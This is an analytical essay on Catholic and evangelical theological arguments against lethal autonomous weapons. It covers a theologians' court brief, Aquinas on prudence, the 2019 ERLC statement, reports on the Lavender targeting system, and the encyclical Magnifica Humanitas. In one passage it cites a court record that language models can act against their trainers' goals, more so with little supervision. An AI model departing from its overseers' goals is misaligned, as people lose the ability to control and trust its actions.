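5. Autonomous weapons therefore fail the rules of just war by definition.

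"Prudential" here refers to prudence as Thomas Aquinas understood it, the virtue of reasoning well about what to do, rather than to caution. Prudence applies general principles to particular situations and ends in a command to act. Suppose an enemy mortar crew is firing from the courtyard of a block of flats. A camera and a good classifier may be enough to find the mortar. Whether to destroy it depends on whom it is hitting, how many people are still in the flats, whether the crew is about to move, and how much destroying it would affect the battle. The commander has no common unit for weighing these considerations, and no rule for deciding in advance how many residents' deaths would be justified.

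In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas asked whether soldiering is a matter of prudence or only of skill. He answered that it is a skill insofar as it has rules for using things such as arms and horses, but that it belongs to prudence insofar as it serves the common good. With this distinction, the theologians can admit that a machine may handle a weapon better than any soldier and still deny that it can decide when the weapon should kill.

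The word "particular" is harder to define. A commander might study a stretch of desert, establish that only enemy tanks are crossing it, and release an autonomous weapon there for twenty minutes. He has judged the attack at that place and time, but not each tank. If his judgment is particular enough, some uses of autonomous weapons pass the test, and the phrase "by definition" is too strong. If he must judge each tank, the brief rules out the weapon but needs to explain why this degree of detail matters when no civilians are nearby. The brief does not choose between these standards, and its phrase "meaningful human oversight" leaves the same question open.

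Paragraph 8 adds reasons that do not depend on Catholic teaching. Autonomous weapons obscure who acted and shift responsibility from people to machines. They also speed up military decisions, perhaps until no person could take part. The brief ranks these reasons below the argument of paragraph 7, which it calls authoritative. That ranking is open to question, because the concerns about speed and responsibility do not depend on just war theory, which the papal encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* calls outdated.

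### Two reasons for the same refusal

In paragraph 9, the theologians say that they oppose autonomous weapons in principle and would not accept them "even if shown to be perfectly reliable". They acknowledge that Anthropic, the company they were supporting, objects instead because of the current limits of the technology.

The court record in California supports this. Anthropic told the department that Claude could not currently carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake would be. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that his proposed limits came from knowing "how these particular models behave", and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in military operations. The company also said that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so its position was not purely technical. But the value at stake could simply be a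 refusal to sell a product for a lethal task that it cannot do safely, which would not be an objection to a weapon that works.

The brief's introduction presents Anthropic's position as closer to the theologians' than this. It attributes to the company the view that handing over such decisions "risks severing moral responsibility from human judgment". This sounds much more like paragraph 8 than like anything in Amodei's emails as the court describes them.

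The theologians do share Anthropic's concern about reliability, and they explain it by comparing generative AI with the self-driving cars made by Waymo. Waymo expects its cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. According to the brief, Waymo considers a risk reasonable when it comes from driving itself, such as a child running into the road, rather than from a fault in the device. Generative AI adds its own statistical unpredictability to that of its surroundings. A weapon that ran on such a model would introduce new errors to an already confusing battlefield.

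If tests showed that Claude had become reliable enough, Anthropic's stated reason for refusing would no longer apply. The theologians' objection would still stand, since no test could answer it. This makes it more durable, but it is also harder to persuade a defence department to accept it, because the department can commission a trial of a weapon's accuracy but not of its prudence.

### The premise the brief leaves out

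An opponent can accept the whole argument about discrimination and proportionality and still ask why a *human* has to do the judging. Both rules seem to describe the attack: who the target is, and how much harm the attack does for how much gain. If an attack satisfies both, it is not obvious that the rules require anything more. Earlier writers on just war assumed a human judge because they knew of no other kind. The brief makes this assumption a condition of justice, and its conclusion then follows very quickly. Camosy told Crux that "War is a human activity" (*Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic*, 2026), but a defender of autonomous weapons would reply that this may be changing.

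The word "dignity" does not connect the brief's argument about weapons to the image of God. It appears in the introduction and in the paragraphs on surveillance, but not in the three on weapons. Where the brief explains dignity, it calls it "inherently relational" and uses it to protect private conversation. Someone who used that word to bring in the image of God would arrive at the relational reading of the image, and at a different argument from the one in paragraph 7.

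The substantive reading fits paragraph 7 better. Aquinas opens the second part of the *Summa*, on human action, by saying that humans are in God's image because they have intellect and free will and are the source of their own acts. A judge of life and death needs these powers because he must understand what a death is, be able to decide either way, and take responsibility for the decision afterwards. With the premise added, the argument is that prudential judgment requires intellect and free will, that the image consists in these powers, and that a machine has neither the powers nor the image, so a human must judge because nothing else on the battlefield can.

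This reconstruction is an inference, but one a Catholic could easily draw. The Catechism of the Catholic Church grounds human dignity in creation in God's image and treats freedom as a special sign of that image. It also leaves the decision whether a war is just to the "prudential judgment" of those responsible for the common good. The brief, however, cites the Catechism only for its teaching on truthfulness and privacy. The theologians may have thought that secular judges would find an argument about proportionality easier to use than one about Genesis.

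Some Christian writers explicitly connect the image of God with the case against autonomous weapons. Word on Fire, an American Catholic media organization, has done so for a general audience. The Protestant theologian Nicole Kunkel does so by drawing on the work of Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smith distinguished reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is calculation, including the sorting and pattern-finding that computers excel at. Judgment is deliberation by someone who is committed to understanding the world correctly, takes responsibility for doing so, and cares what happens if he fails.

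Smith's contrast clarifies the brief's phrase "not mere pattern matching." A system that labels a figure on a road as a combatant has matched an image to a category. If the figure is a farmer, the system has made an error, but the error does not matter to it. A soldier who makes the same mistake can know that he has killed a man. Smith does not need the image of God to say this, so Kunkel's use of him raises a fair question about what the doctrine adds. An atheist could hold that machines only reckon and reach the same conclusion about weapons.

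The substantive reading identifies the image of God with powers such as understanding and will, which makes their use in killing a religious matter. But as long as everyone agrees that machines lack these powers, the doctrine adds little, because the argument depends on the powers themselves. The doctrine matters more when people disagree about what machines lack. Someone who believes that reason and freedom belong to a nature that God created has grounds to doubt that engineers have reproduced them, even when a machine behaves as if it has them.

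Theologians had taken up the same question before the brief. *Can Lethal Autonomous Weapons Be Just?* (Herzfeld, 2022) appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Moral Theology* on artificial intelligence, to which Brian Patrick Green also contributed. Its title applies the word "just" to the weapons themselves, which offers a useful test of the brief. People ordinarily call an act or an agent just, and a rifle is neither. If an autonomous weapon is a tool like a rifle, only its user can be just or unjust, and paragraph 7 has to show that the user has failed to judge. If it is more like an agent, the question is whether it has the powers that justice requires. In 2002 Herzfeld preferred the relational reading, on which the important question would be whether the weapon can stand in any relationship with the person it kills.

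### If a machine judged as well as a person

The phrase "mere pattern matching" seemed easier to defend a few years ago than it does now. By late 2026 the strongest AI systems could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. The California court noted that Claude, with access to tools, can carry out tasks without continuing direction from a user. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and take part in offensive cyber operations. An opponent of the brief can reasonably say that if these systems are only matching patterns, pattern matching can do much of what people used to call judgment.

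This evidence has limits. The same court recorded that language models can give answers that depart from their trainers' goals or reflect mistaken judgments in their training data, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. The ability to produce a mathematical proof is also a poor guide to performance in war, because others can check each step of a proof. Nobody can check that way whether a mortar was worth four residents' lives, and reasonable commanders would disagree. But it would be rash to base a permanent ban on the claim that no machine will ever match commanders at such decisions.

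Aquinas gives the brief's opponent some further support. He raised the objection that particular situations are endless in number, so no mind can grasp them all. He answered that experience reduces them to a limited number of things that usually happen, and that knowing these is enough for human prudence. This is close to describing how patterns are learned from examples. Pattern matching is evidently part of prudence, so the brief can argue only that prudence is not "mere" pattern matching.

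Aquinas also compares prudence with craft. A craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is a better craftsman than one who makes it by accident, but a person who does wrong on purpose fails more badly at prudence than one who does it by accident. A grammarian can write a bad sentence as a joke and still be a good grammarian, while a commander who knowingly orders a disproportionate strike acts imprudently. Prudence therefore includes wanting the right thing, which is why Aquinas held that nobody can have it without the moral virtues.

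On this account, a machine could give the same answer as a prudent commander every time and still have no prudence, because it would have the skill but not the will. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, similarly separates performing a task from thinking. If machines become good enough, their improvement would defeat Anthropic's reason, but it would not answer the theologians' main one, which is that a machine is not the right kind of thing to judge, however well it scores on tests.

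The opponent will respond to that reply by asking why, if the verdicts are the same, it matters whether a virtuous will produced them, especially if the machine's record turned out to be better than the soldiers'. It matters in just war theory because outcomes have never been the only test. Aquinas held that a legitimate authority with a just cause still fights unjustly if its intention is wicked, so the state of the person who decides is part of what makes the act right or wrong.

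But the commander who releases an autonomous weapon may have good intentions and may have thought hard about the risk to civilians. If the machine lacks prudence, he can supply it, as he does for a rifle or a shell. The theologians then have to argue that his judgment came too early or was too general to cover the death that followed, which brings them back to the unexplained word "particular". Their argument depends more on what a commander's judgment can cover than on what machines can do. Paragraph 7 does not rule out a system that finds a target, sets out the considerations and waits for a person to decide, as long as the person really does decide.

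A more radical version of the objection is that a machine might one day have real understanding and a real will. Aquinas counted angels among the bearers of the image, so he could not exclude such a machine just because it was not human. Catholics can reply that, as their Church teaches, God creates each human soul directly and parents do not produce it, so presumably engineers could not produce one either. No behaviour by a machine could count against this reply, but it protects the argument only for people who already accept the doctrine of the soul. A court, a defence ministry or a Christian with a different view of the soul would need another reason.

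### People who cannot judge

If the image of God is the capacity for judgments such as weighing military advantage against civilian harm, newborn babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities seem to lack it. A theory meant to leave decisions to kill to humans would then deny the image to some of the uninvolved people whom war most often kills.

Aquinas avoided this result because he placed the image in the nature of the mind, and he applied this idea in his treatment of prudence. He wrote that baptized children who are too young to reason already have prudence as a gift from God, though they cannot yet exercise it, and that the same is true of people who never gain the use of reason. He therefore did not treat a person's failure to exercise a power as proof that the person lacked it.

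The usual defence of this view distinguishes lacking something from being deprived of it. A stone cannot see, but nobody calls it blind, because sight does not belong to stones. A blind woman is deprived of sight, because it does belong to human beings. In the same way, a child who will never reason is a rational creature with an impairment, while a missile's inability to reason is not an impairment. The defender can therefore say that the child bears the image and the missile does not, although neither can make a proportionality judgment.

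Critics object that the child in the example will never reason, and they see no grounds for crediting her with a power just because most members of her species have it. The disagreement depends largely on whether natural kinds are real and define what an individual is, as Aquinas and Aristotle thought, or are only convenient ways of sorting individuals. Someone who takes the second view will not accept the comparison with blindness. The dispute is much older than autonomous weapons and also arises in debates about abortion and the care of people with dementia.

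Even if the defence succeeds, it changes the decider argument. An infant bears the image but is not qualified to order an air strike, so a decider must both bear the image and be able to exercise the powers that go with it. A future machine might seem able to exercise those powers without bearing the image, and its exclusion would then rest entirely on its nature. The brief's language about prudence and pattern matching cannot by itself explain why an infant has a standing that the machine lacks, because an infant cannot exercise prudence either.

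A theologian could avoid this problem by taking the relational reading, which protects the infant without any theory of natural kinds. But that reading also removes the link between the image and judgment that made the substantive reading useful to the brief, so the theologian would need a new argument for why a being outside that relationship may not select a target. Treating the decision to kill as an office would more clearly separate bearing the image from having the authority to make that decision, because people can honour someone fully without appointing her to a post.

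## The evangelical statement of 2019: the argument from entrusted authority

Anyone who treats the decision to kill as an office has to explain who granted it and on what terms. American evangelicals offered an answer in *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, which the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) released in Washington on 11 April 2019. The ERLC is the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. In *Nine months later*, the ERLC described the statement as the first set of principles for artificial intelligence from a Protestant group.

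According to Christianity Today (2019), the drafters were experts in business, public policy, technology, ethics and biblical theology. More than 70 leaders signed the statement. In each of its twelve articles, the signatories affirm some things and deny others. In 2023 the Convention passed its own resolution on AI at its annual meeting, and the resolution quotes the statement. ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands*, a guide for churches, reprints both texts.

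### The articles on the image and on war

In Article 1, on the image of God, the signatories affirm that God gave every human being "intrinsic and equal worth, dignity, and moral agency". They deny that any technology should usurp "the dominion and stewardship which has been entrusted solely to humanity by God", or that people should credit technology with moral agency.

Dominion and stewardship belong to the functional reading of the image, while moral agency sounds more like the substantive reading. The later guide adds that human dignity does not rest on "mere capacities" and that people are "inherently relational beings", so the ERLC has never settled on one reading. But the signatories use the idea of an entrusted authority again when they discuss government and war, to make an argument that the Catholic theologians' brief did not make.

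In Article 10, on war, the signatories accept the use of AI and affirm that it may reduce loss of life and better protect noncombatants. They require "human oversight or review" of any lethal action "conducted or substantially enabled by AI", and they hold that human agents "bear full moral responsibility" for whatever the system does. They deny "that human agency or moral culpability in war can be delegated to AI".

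The article on war does not mention the image of God. Its biblical references include Genesis 4:10, where Abel's blood cries out to God from the ground, and Romans 13:4, on the ruler who bears the sword, but not Genesis 1 or Genesis 9:6. Readers must therefore infer the link between the image and the rule about war from Article 1, by way of Article 11, where the signatories say that AI should never receive the "governing authority" that God has granted "to human beings alone".

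### The argument step by step

With the missing steps added, the argument runs:

1. God made human beings in his image and entrusted rule over creation to them alone.
2. Authority over other people's lives is a separate and narrower grant, which God gives to rulers as his servants.
3. Whoever holds this authority holds it in trust and must answer to God for its use.
4. A trustee may use tools and take advice, but may not hand the trust to something that cannot answer for it.
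5. A machine cannot answer for anything.
6. Rulers and soldiers may therefore use machines in war, but may not leave the decision to kill to them.

Engelhardt and Kessler noticed that Genesis 1 gives humanity no rule over fellow humans, and Step 2 addresses this problem. Romans 13:4 does give some people authority over wrongdoers, but an enemy conscript may have done nothing wrong. Just war thinkers have long stretched the verse to cover war. A Protestant who accepts that reading already relies on a tradition of interpretation as well as on the text.

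Steps 3 and 5 come from Article 3, where the signatories say that God will judge only humanity, for its own actions and for those of its tools. Step 4 is the least explicit, and its nearest source is the same article's denial that people "can or should cede" their accountability to AI.

A guardian who looks after an orphan's inheritance shows why step 4 is plausible. He may use a calculator or consult a broker, but if he lets a program spend the money and never looks at the accounts, he has failed as a guardian, even if the program invests well. The argument therefore does not depend on machines making mistakes. It also does not depend on how well they reason, whereas the brief's argument from prudential judgment partly does. In Article 12, the signatories expect AI to "far surpass many human abilities".

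### The responsibility gap

Suppose an autonomous weapon misclassifies a family as a patrol and kills them. The commander could not have predicted the error, the programmers did not choose the target, and nobody can put the weapon on trial. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where people have been wrongly killed but no person seems to deserve the blame.

Reed treats the gap as a temptation as well as a legal difficulty. She pairs Eve's excuse in Genesis 3:13, "The serpent deceived me, and I ate", with a modern one, "The machine took its own decision and fired." The theologian Oliver O'Donovan had suggested to her that autonomous weapons could become another way for people to appear to shed responsibility. She asks whether building weapons on deep learning is an attempt to put decisions "beyond the reach of divine address". Jesus's command to a disciple to put his sword back has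 meaning only because the disciple can obey it.

Reed also thinks that careless language makes it easier to blame the weapon, because it leads people to believe that the weapon reasons as they do. The *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 guide to the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon as one programmed to apply "human-like reasoning". She objects that a system is quite unlike a soldier making a split-second choice under fire if nobody can reconstruct how it reached its decision. The contrast is less sharp than she makes it, since nobody can inspect the soldier's brain either. But a court can question him and punish him if his answers are bad.

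Reed's remedy is a legally binding chain of accountability. One person trained the software, another approved the funding, a minister set the policy and a commander released the weapon, and each should answer for their own part in the death. She also asks whether voters and investors belong in the chain. On this view, people create the accountability gap by failing to assign responsibility, and better law could close much of it. So she thinks Christians can want a ban while preparing rules for the weapons it would miss.

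In 2026, two evangelical writers connected the subject to the image of God more directly than Article 10 does. Andrew Walker, a Southern Baptist ethicist and fellow of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative Washington think tank, quotes Genesis 9:6 in *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* (National Review, 2026). He accepts that AI may identify targets and analyse intelligence. He objects to the move from "assistance" to "authorization", which he says "changes who holds moral responsibility when the shot is fired".

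That is hard to reconcile with Article 10, which leaves full responsibility with human agents whatever the system does. If Article 10 is right, a commander who lets a weapon authorize its own attacks is as responsible as before. Walker would do better to say that the commander has stopped doing what he is responsible for doing.

In The Washington Stand's *Pope Leo’s AI Warning and the Machine Reckoning America Must Face* (2026), Robert Maginnis, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel at the Family Research Council, writes that accountability before God "is personal and cannot be transferred to code". He also writes that accountability "evaporates" once machines select and attack faster than people can deliberate. These claims appear to contradict each other, but they are consistent if the first concerns God's judgment and the second concerns human courts. God still knows who released the weapon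 and why, while a military court may be unable to establish who, if anyone, made the decision. Believers have reason to care about the court as well, because Genesis 9:6, in its usual translation, gives human beings a role in holding killers to account.

### Rulers have always delegated killing

A king who goes to war rarely does the fighting. He passes his authority to generals, who pass it down to lieutenants and privates. A defender of autonomous weapons can ask why authority that may pass through so many people may not also pass to a machine.

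The best answer is that everyone in the chain of command can understand an order, refuse it if it is unlawful, and stand trial for obeying it. When a general authorizes a captain to attack a village, both must answer for the attack. Passing the task on to a machine adds no one else who can be held responsible. Rabbi Nevins relied on a similar point when he compared today's machines to a courtyard, which cannot refuse an order.

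The defender can then argue instead that the weapon is only a tool, so the captain has delegated nothing. Article 10 seems to support this, because if full responsibility always stays with human beings, it is not clear what the captain has given away.

One reply is that being responsible for a decision is different from making it, and a trust can require both. The guardian remains liable for every penny the program spends, which is why people can blame him for never looking at the accounts. But then accountability alone does not produce a rule against autonomous weapons. Exodus holds the owner of an ox known to gore accountable if it kills someone, but does not forbid him to own it. The argument also needs the claim that taking a life is one of the decisions a trustee must make in person. The signatories come close to asserting this when they deny that "human agency" in war can be delegated,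 but they do not argue for it.

One serious reason to require a human decision before a machine kills is that people can correct most other delegated decisions afterward. A guardian who audits a program's spending each month can recover some of the losses, but nobody can restore a life. This reason depends little on the image of God, though, and an atheist could accept it.

### Could someone appoint a machine to the office?

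An opponent can use the functional reading against the decider argument, even though it seemed at first to protect that argument from progress in AI. If an office depends only on appointment, a legislature could appoint a machine, just as it appoints judges and generals whom God never named individually.

An evangelical would reply that a legislature can appoint only those to whom God has already given the authority. Middleton's work on Genesis partly supports this, since he holds that every man and woman has the royal title. A state that makes someone a judge gives a particular task to a person who already shares in humanity's office. A machine does not share in that office, so the state cannot appoint it.

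The Alabama Baptist State Convention came close to this position in November 2026. Yaffee (2026) reports in ‘No machine bears the image of God’ that the convention's resolution refers to a moral responsibility "which no machine can possess or confer". The passages he quotes are not about war, but if a machine cannot confer responsibility, then a soldier who attacks on a program's instructions has received no authority from the program and needs it from a person.

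The reply has two weak points. First, Genesis 1 gives rule to humanity, but "solely" is the signatories' word. The chapter contrasts humans with fish, birds and livestock, and its writer had no reason to exclude machines. Second, states and courts already exercise authority over life, although neither is a human being made in God's image. Evangelicals can say that a state acts only through people, and that God and other people can call those people to account. That seems right, but the argument then depends again on whether someone can be held to account, rather than on the mere fact that God appointed humans.

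Article 3 also excludes machines on the ground that technology is "incapable of possessing the capacity for moral agency or responsibility". The signatories extend this to any AI "that will ever be created". Because this claim is about capacities, an opponent could try to refute it by building a machine that gives reasons, regrets its mistakes and accepts correction. The claim that God granted authority to humans is less vulnerable to such evidence, but it would not persuade a defence ministry that does not believe in that grant.

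### Is building such weapons an exercise of dominion?

The idea of dominion can also support the case for autonomous weapons. In Article 2 the signatories call developing AI, when it accords with God's will, an example of obeying the command to steward creation. An earlier Christianity Today article called AI a "God-given tool" and argued that it could prevent accidental killings by making missiles and drones more accurate. An engineer who builds an autonomous weapon might say that she is obeying the command in Genesis by ruling over metal and electricity, and that she is also protecting her neighbours.

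The reply is that her dominion covers the metal but not the people the weapon will be aimed at. It may justify building better sensors or a machine that destroys rockets, but not releasing a machine against human beings, which requires the narrower authority of Romans 13 and must meet its conditions. The same *Christianity Today* article called for a human in the loop.

The distinction leaves the engineer more freedom than some opponents of these weapons would like, since she may build the machine so long as nobody uses it wrongly. The ERLC's guide gives less support to that freedom, because it denies that technology is neutral and tells Christians to ask whether they should use a tool, not only whether they can. A weapon designed to attack people without approval encourages its owner to use it that way.

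### "Oversight or review"

Read literally, Article 10 requires either oversight or review, not both. Oversight can mean watching a weapon and stopping it if something goes wrong, as at level 4 of the scale that Engelhardt and Kessler use. Review can take place after the attack. On this reading, the article allows a machine to select and kill a person as long as an officer reads the report afterwards. The phrase "conducted … by AI" shows that the drafters had in mind attacks that a machine carries out, as well as those it assists.

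The denial in the same article rules out delegating human agency in war, so a person has to exercise it. Someone who only reads a report after a man has been killed has not exercised agency in killing him. The fairer interpretation is therefore probably that "review" means checking a proposed attack before it happens. But the article does not specify this, and a defence department could quote it accurately to justify reviewing attacks only afterwards.

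Other evangelicals have read Article 10 as a prohibition. The Gospel Coalition's *Why Christians Should Lead the Ban on Killer Robots* quotes the statement's requirement of oversight or review and its denial of delegation to support a ban, though Article 10 does not propose one. Its main argument, based on the rule against attacking noncombatants, is that God gave people a moral sense with which to recognize a real threat, and that no pattern-matching algorithm can have that sense. This is a claim about what machines can do, so technical progress could undermine it more easily than an argument from entrusted authority.

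Religious leaders, including rabbis, Latter-day Saint women, a Catholic monsignor and Buddhists, have since asked Congress for something more exact, in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published in April 2026. They want soldiers to be "entrusted to make the final decision" on taking a life. Before any strike on a target that AI recommends, someone would have to study the case for the strike, check that it is lawful, and give "clear, affirmative authorization". They would allow exceptions for emergencies and for systems such as missile defence, where delay is dangerous. The letter mentions the sanctity of life and human dignity but not the image of God.

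Pope Leo XIV similarly requires human control to be "effective, self-aware and responsible", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). Three members of the US Congress were less careful when they introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in July 2026. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the act would forbid intentionally lethal strikes without "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop", a summary with the same troublesome "or".

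### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

Even prior approval may not be enough. Reed describes a drone attack that killed Faisal bin Ali Jaber's brother-in-law and nephew. The brother-in-law preached against Al Qaeda, and three men who may have belonged to the group had come to talk to him. Software that analysed intercepted signals marked the meeting as suspicious. It could detect the meeting, but not whether the preacher was plotting with the men or arguing against them.

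The Israeli military's reported use of the Lavender system in Gaza raises the problem on a much larger scale. On 3 April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune's summary (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 according to how many characteristics they shared with known militants. At one point it listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. The officers said the military knew the system was only about 90 per cent accurate. *Fortune* could not verify their account.

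On this account, Lavender only suggests targets, so it belongs at level 2 of the scale and is not an autonomous weapon. Davit Khachatryan of the Center for International Policy writes that such tools are normally "firmly subordinate to human choice", because nothing happens until a person approves.

The officers described a cursory approval process. According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, the army gave sweeping permission early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require officers to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he would spend about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man.

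At that speed one officer could go through all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. If the 10 per cent error rate held across the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would reveal the mistake if Lavender had listed a woman, but not if it had listed a male teacher or ambulance driver.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. A spokesman quoted by UPI (2024) said the database was "not a list of operatives eligible for attack". He said analysts had to make an independent examination, and each target needed approval from both an intelligence officer and a field commander. In a press reply preserved by the AI Incident Database, the military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who was one. In a longer statement in June, the IDF (2024) presented Lavender and a second system, Habsora, as tools to support intelligence analysis,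 and pointed out that the press reports relied on unidentified sources.

The accounts are partly consistent, as Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) noted, since both describe software that gathers data and people who act on it. The article suggested that the tools could be a useful starting point if enough analysts then studied each name. The dispute is over whether they did. The military's evidence is largely what its directives require, while the officers described what they said happened in practice.

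Later research has supported some of the criticism without settling that dispute. Human Rights Watch (September 2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. Neither finding establishes how long officers spent on each name. Writing more broadly about military AI in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that armies formally keep a human in the loop, but that pressure, opaque systems and automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily) undermine the human's role.

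If the officers' account is accurate, it is doubtful that a twenty-second approval exercises an authority that God has entrusted to anyone. The short time is not decisive, since a soldier who sees a man raise a rifle may have less than a second, but he has seen the rifle and can say so afterwards. The officer with Lavender's list could say only that the system had produced a name and that the name belonged to a man. He could not explain why this man was a target, as the functional argument requires of whoever holds the office.

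The army could reply that someone senior exercised the authority by approving the use of the lists and accepting their error rate. That person answers for the policy, and Reed's chain of accountability would begin with him. But Romans 13:4 grants the sword against the wrongdoer, and if one listed person in ten is expected to be the wrong one, somebody needs to look for those mistakes before the bomb falls. The twenty-second check would count as "review" under the literal wording of Article 10. It would fail the standard in the 2026 letter to Congress, because the officer authorized the attack without examining the choice. The procedure the military describes, with independent analysis and two approvals, could meet both standards.

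## The encyclical Magnifica Humanitas: the argument from recognizing a person

The evangelical statement calls for whoever orders a death to be able to answer for it. Pope Leo XIV (2026) goes further in *Magnifica Humanitas*, ruling out entrusting lethal decisions to artificial systems, partly because moral judgment involves "the recognition of the other as a person". An officer who could explain his choice of target only by citing a score would have an explanation of sorts, but he would not have recognized the target as a person.

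An encyclical is a letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church, and Leo also addresses this one to "all men and women of goodwill". He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* founded modern Catholic social teaching. According to The Washington Stand, he presented it ten days later alongside a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that fourteen Catholic scholars had supported in court that March. The encyclical's 245 numbered paragraphs range from the history of Catholic social teaching to education, work and war, and only four of them, 197 to 200, deal specifically with AI in weapons.

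### Dignity as a gift

Leo lays the foundation much earlier, in paragraphs 48 to 53. He begins with God, whom he describes as a communion of three Persons, "love itself in relationship". In paragraph 50 he writes that men and women bear the image of this "Triune God", which he takes to mean that God wants every person to enter into communion with him, with others and with creation. This is the relational reading of the image, and Karl Barth also began from a relationship within God.

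Leo seems to place the image of God in the relationship itself, as Herzfeld thought Barth did, rather than in a capacity for relationship. He says that human dignity "does not depend on a person's abilities, wealth or position in life", or on whether someone has chosen well or badly. God gives it before the person has done anything, so a newborn and a soldier in a coma have it in full.

Paragraph 52 distinguishes four senses of dignity. Moral dignity concerns how someone directs his choices, social dignity concerns his living conditions and the respect he receives, and existential dignity is his own sense of his worth. These three can grow or shrink, but ontological dignity, which every human being has simply by existing, cannot. A fighter who has murdered prisoners has ruined his moral dignity, and if his captors then keep him in filth, they damage his social dignity, but his ontological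 dignity is still the same as his captors'. Leo calls ontological dignity infinite because God's love is infinite and unconditional.

The other readings of the image also appear in the encyclical. When Leo writes about work, he says people made in the Creator's image continue God's activity, which is close to the functional reading. Near the end, he says dignity "can also be seen in" our capacity to think critically, choose freely and love. That sounds like the substantive reading, but here the capacities are signs of dignity, not its basis.

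### Four paragraphs on weapons

Leo opens the passage on weapons by warning that autonomous weapons are becoming easier to deploy, which makes war more "feasible" and weakens the principle that force is a last resort in self-defence. He therefore wants "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on military AI, to protect human dignity and the sanctity of life and to prevent an arms race.

Paragraph 198 contains the main argument. Some people speak of "artificial moral agents", machines that might tell right from wrong more consistently than humans. Leo replies that moral judgment "cannot be reduced to calculation", because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person. He therefore concludes that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems.

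Conscience is close to what the Catholic theologians meant by prudential judgment in their court brief, and the evangelical signatories had already said that nobody could delegate personal responsibility. Of the three grounds, only recognition is new. It fits the relational reading best because it concerns how the person who decides to kill relates to the person who dies.

In paragraph 199 Leo gives three criteria for judging military technology:

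- **Personal responsibility.** The people who design, train, authorize and use a system must be identifiable and must answer for their decisions.
- **Time for moral judgment.** Speed and efficiency should never be the supreme motive when a decision in war is irreversible.
- **Protection of civilians.** Those who select targets must not confuse combatants with noncombatants, and technology that allows attacks "without seeing the face of human beings" lowers the moral threshold of conflict.

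He then derives three requirements in paragraph 200. Investigators must be able to reconstruct how a system and its users reached a decision, so that no one can shift the blame onto "the machine". The decision to use lethal force must stay under human control and may not pass to "opaque or automated processes". States also need a shared framework to slow the arms race and to protect civilians and the infrastructure they depend on.

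The "or" in the second requirement makes it stricter, because Leo forbids both automating the decision and delegating it to an opaque process. The "or" in the evangelicals' "oversight or review" created a loophole instead. An officer who approves a name in twenty seconds has not automated the decision, but if he cannot find out why the software chose that name, he has arguably delegated the decision to an opaque process.

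The scope of the rule is less clear. "Otherwise irreversible" could cover the destruction of a dam, which no argument from the image of God in the victim would cover by itself. But Leo speaks of constraints and control, and does not call in these paragraphs for a ban on building autonomous weapons. He also doesn't say whether a supervisor who can stop an attack, but need not approve it, has "effective" control. He welcomes efforts to give AI systems values and sound judgment "as far as possible", but objects to treating those safeguards as a reason to let the machine make the decision.

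### From the image to the weapon

None of the four paragraphs mentions the image of God, and neither does the rest of the chapter on war (paragraphs 182 to 228). Leo mentions it when he writes about the history of Catholic social teaching, human dignity, solidarity, work and slavery. To argue from the image to the rule on weapons, a reader has to connect paragraph 50 to paragraph 198 and supply one step that the encyclical doesn't provide.

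| Step | Paragraphs | Does Leo state it? |
|---|---|---|
| God made every person in his image, for relationship | 50 | Yes |
| Every person therefore has a dignity that no failure or wrongdoing can diminish | 50, 52, 53 | Yes |
| Those who use AI in war must respect that dignity | 183, 197 | Yes |
| Respecting people's dignity includes recognizing them as persons | 114, 217 | In part, about care and about victims of war |
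| Whoever decides to kill someone owes him that recognition | none | No, the reader must supply it |
| A machine cannot recognize a person | 99, 122, 198 | By implication |
| Nobody may entrust the decision to kill to a machine | 198 | Yes |

The fourth step has some support in the encyclical. In paragraph 114, Leo judges a civilization partly by whether its people can "recognize the other as a face" and see more in him than the function he performs. His examples are reading to a child and keeping an elderly person company. Paragraph 217 is closer to the subject because it concerns people who have suffered in war and "the dignity of being recognized and heard". But there he is asking the public to listen to victims afterwards, not describing what an attacker owes a target beforehand.

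The missing fifth step matters because paragraph 198 treats recognition as one part of moral judgment, so its sentence on recognition sets a standard for whoever decides. Taken alone, that sentence supports an argument about the decider. It supports an argument about the victim only if the person killed had a claim to recognition and the killer ignored it. Leo hints at this when he complains that AI reduces "victims to data", but he never says that the target has such a claim.

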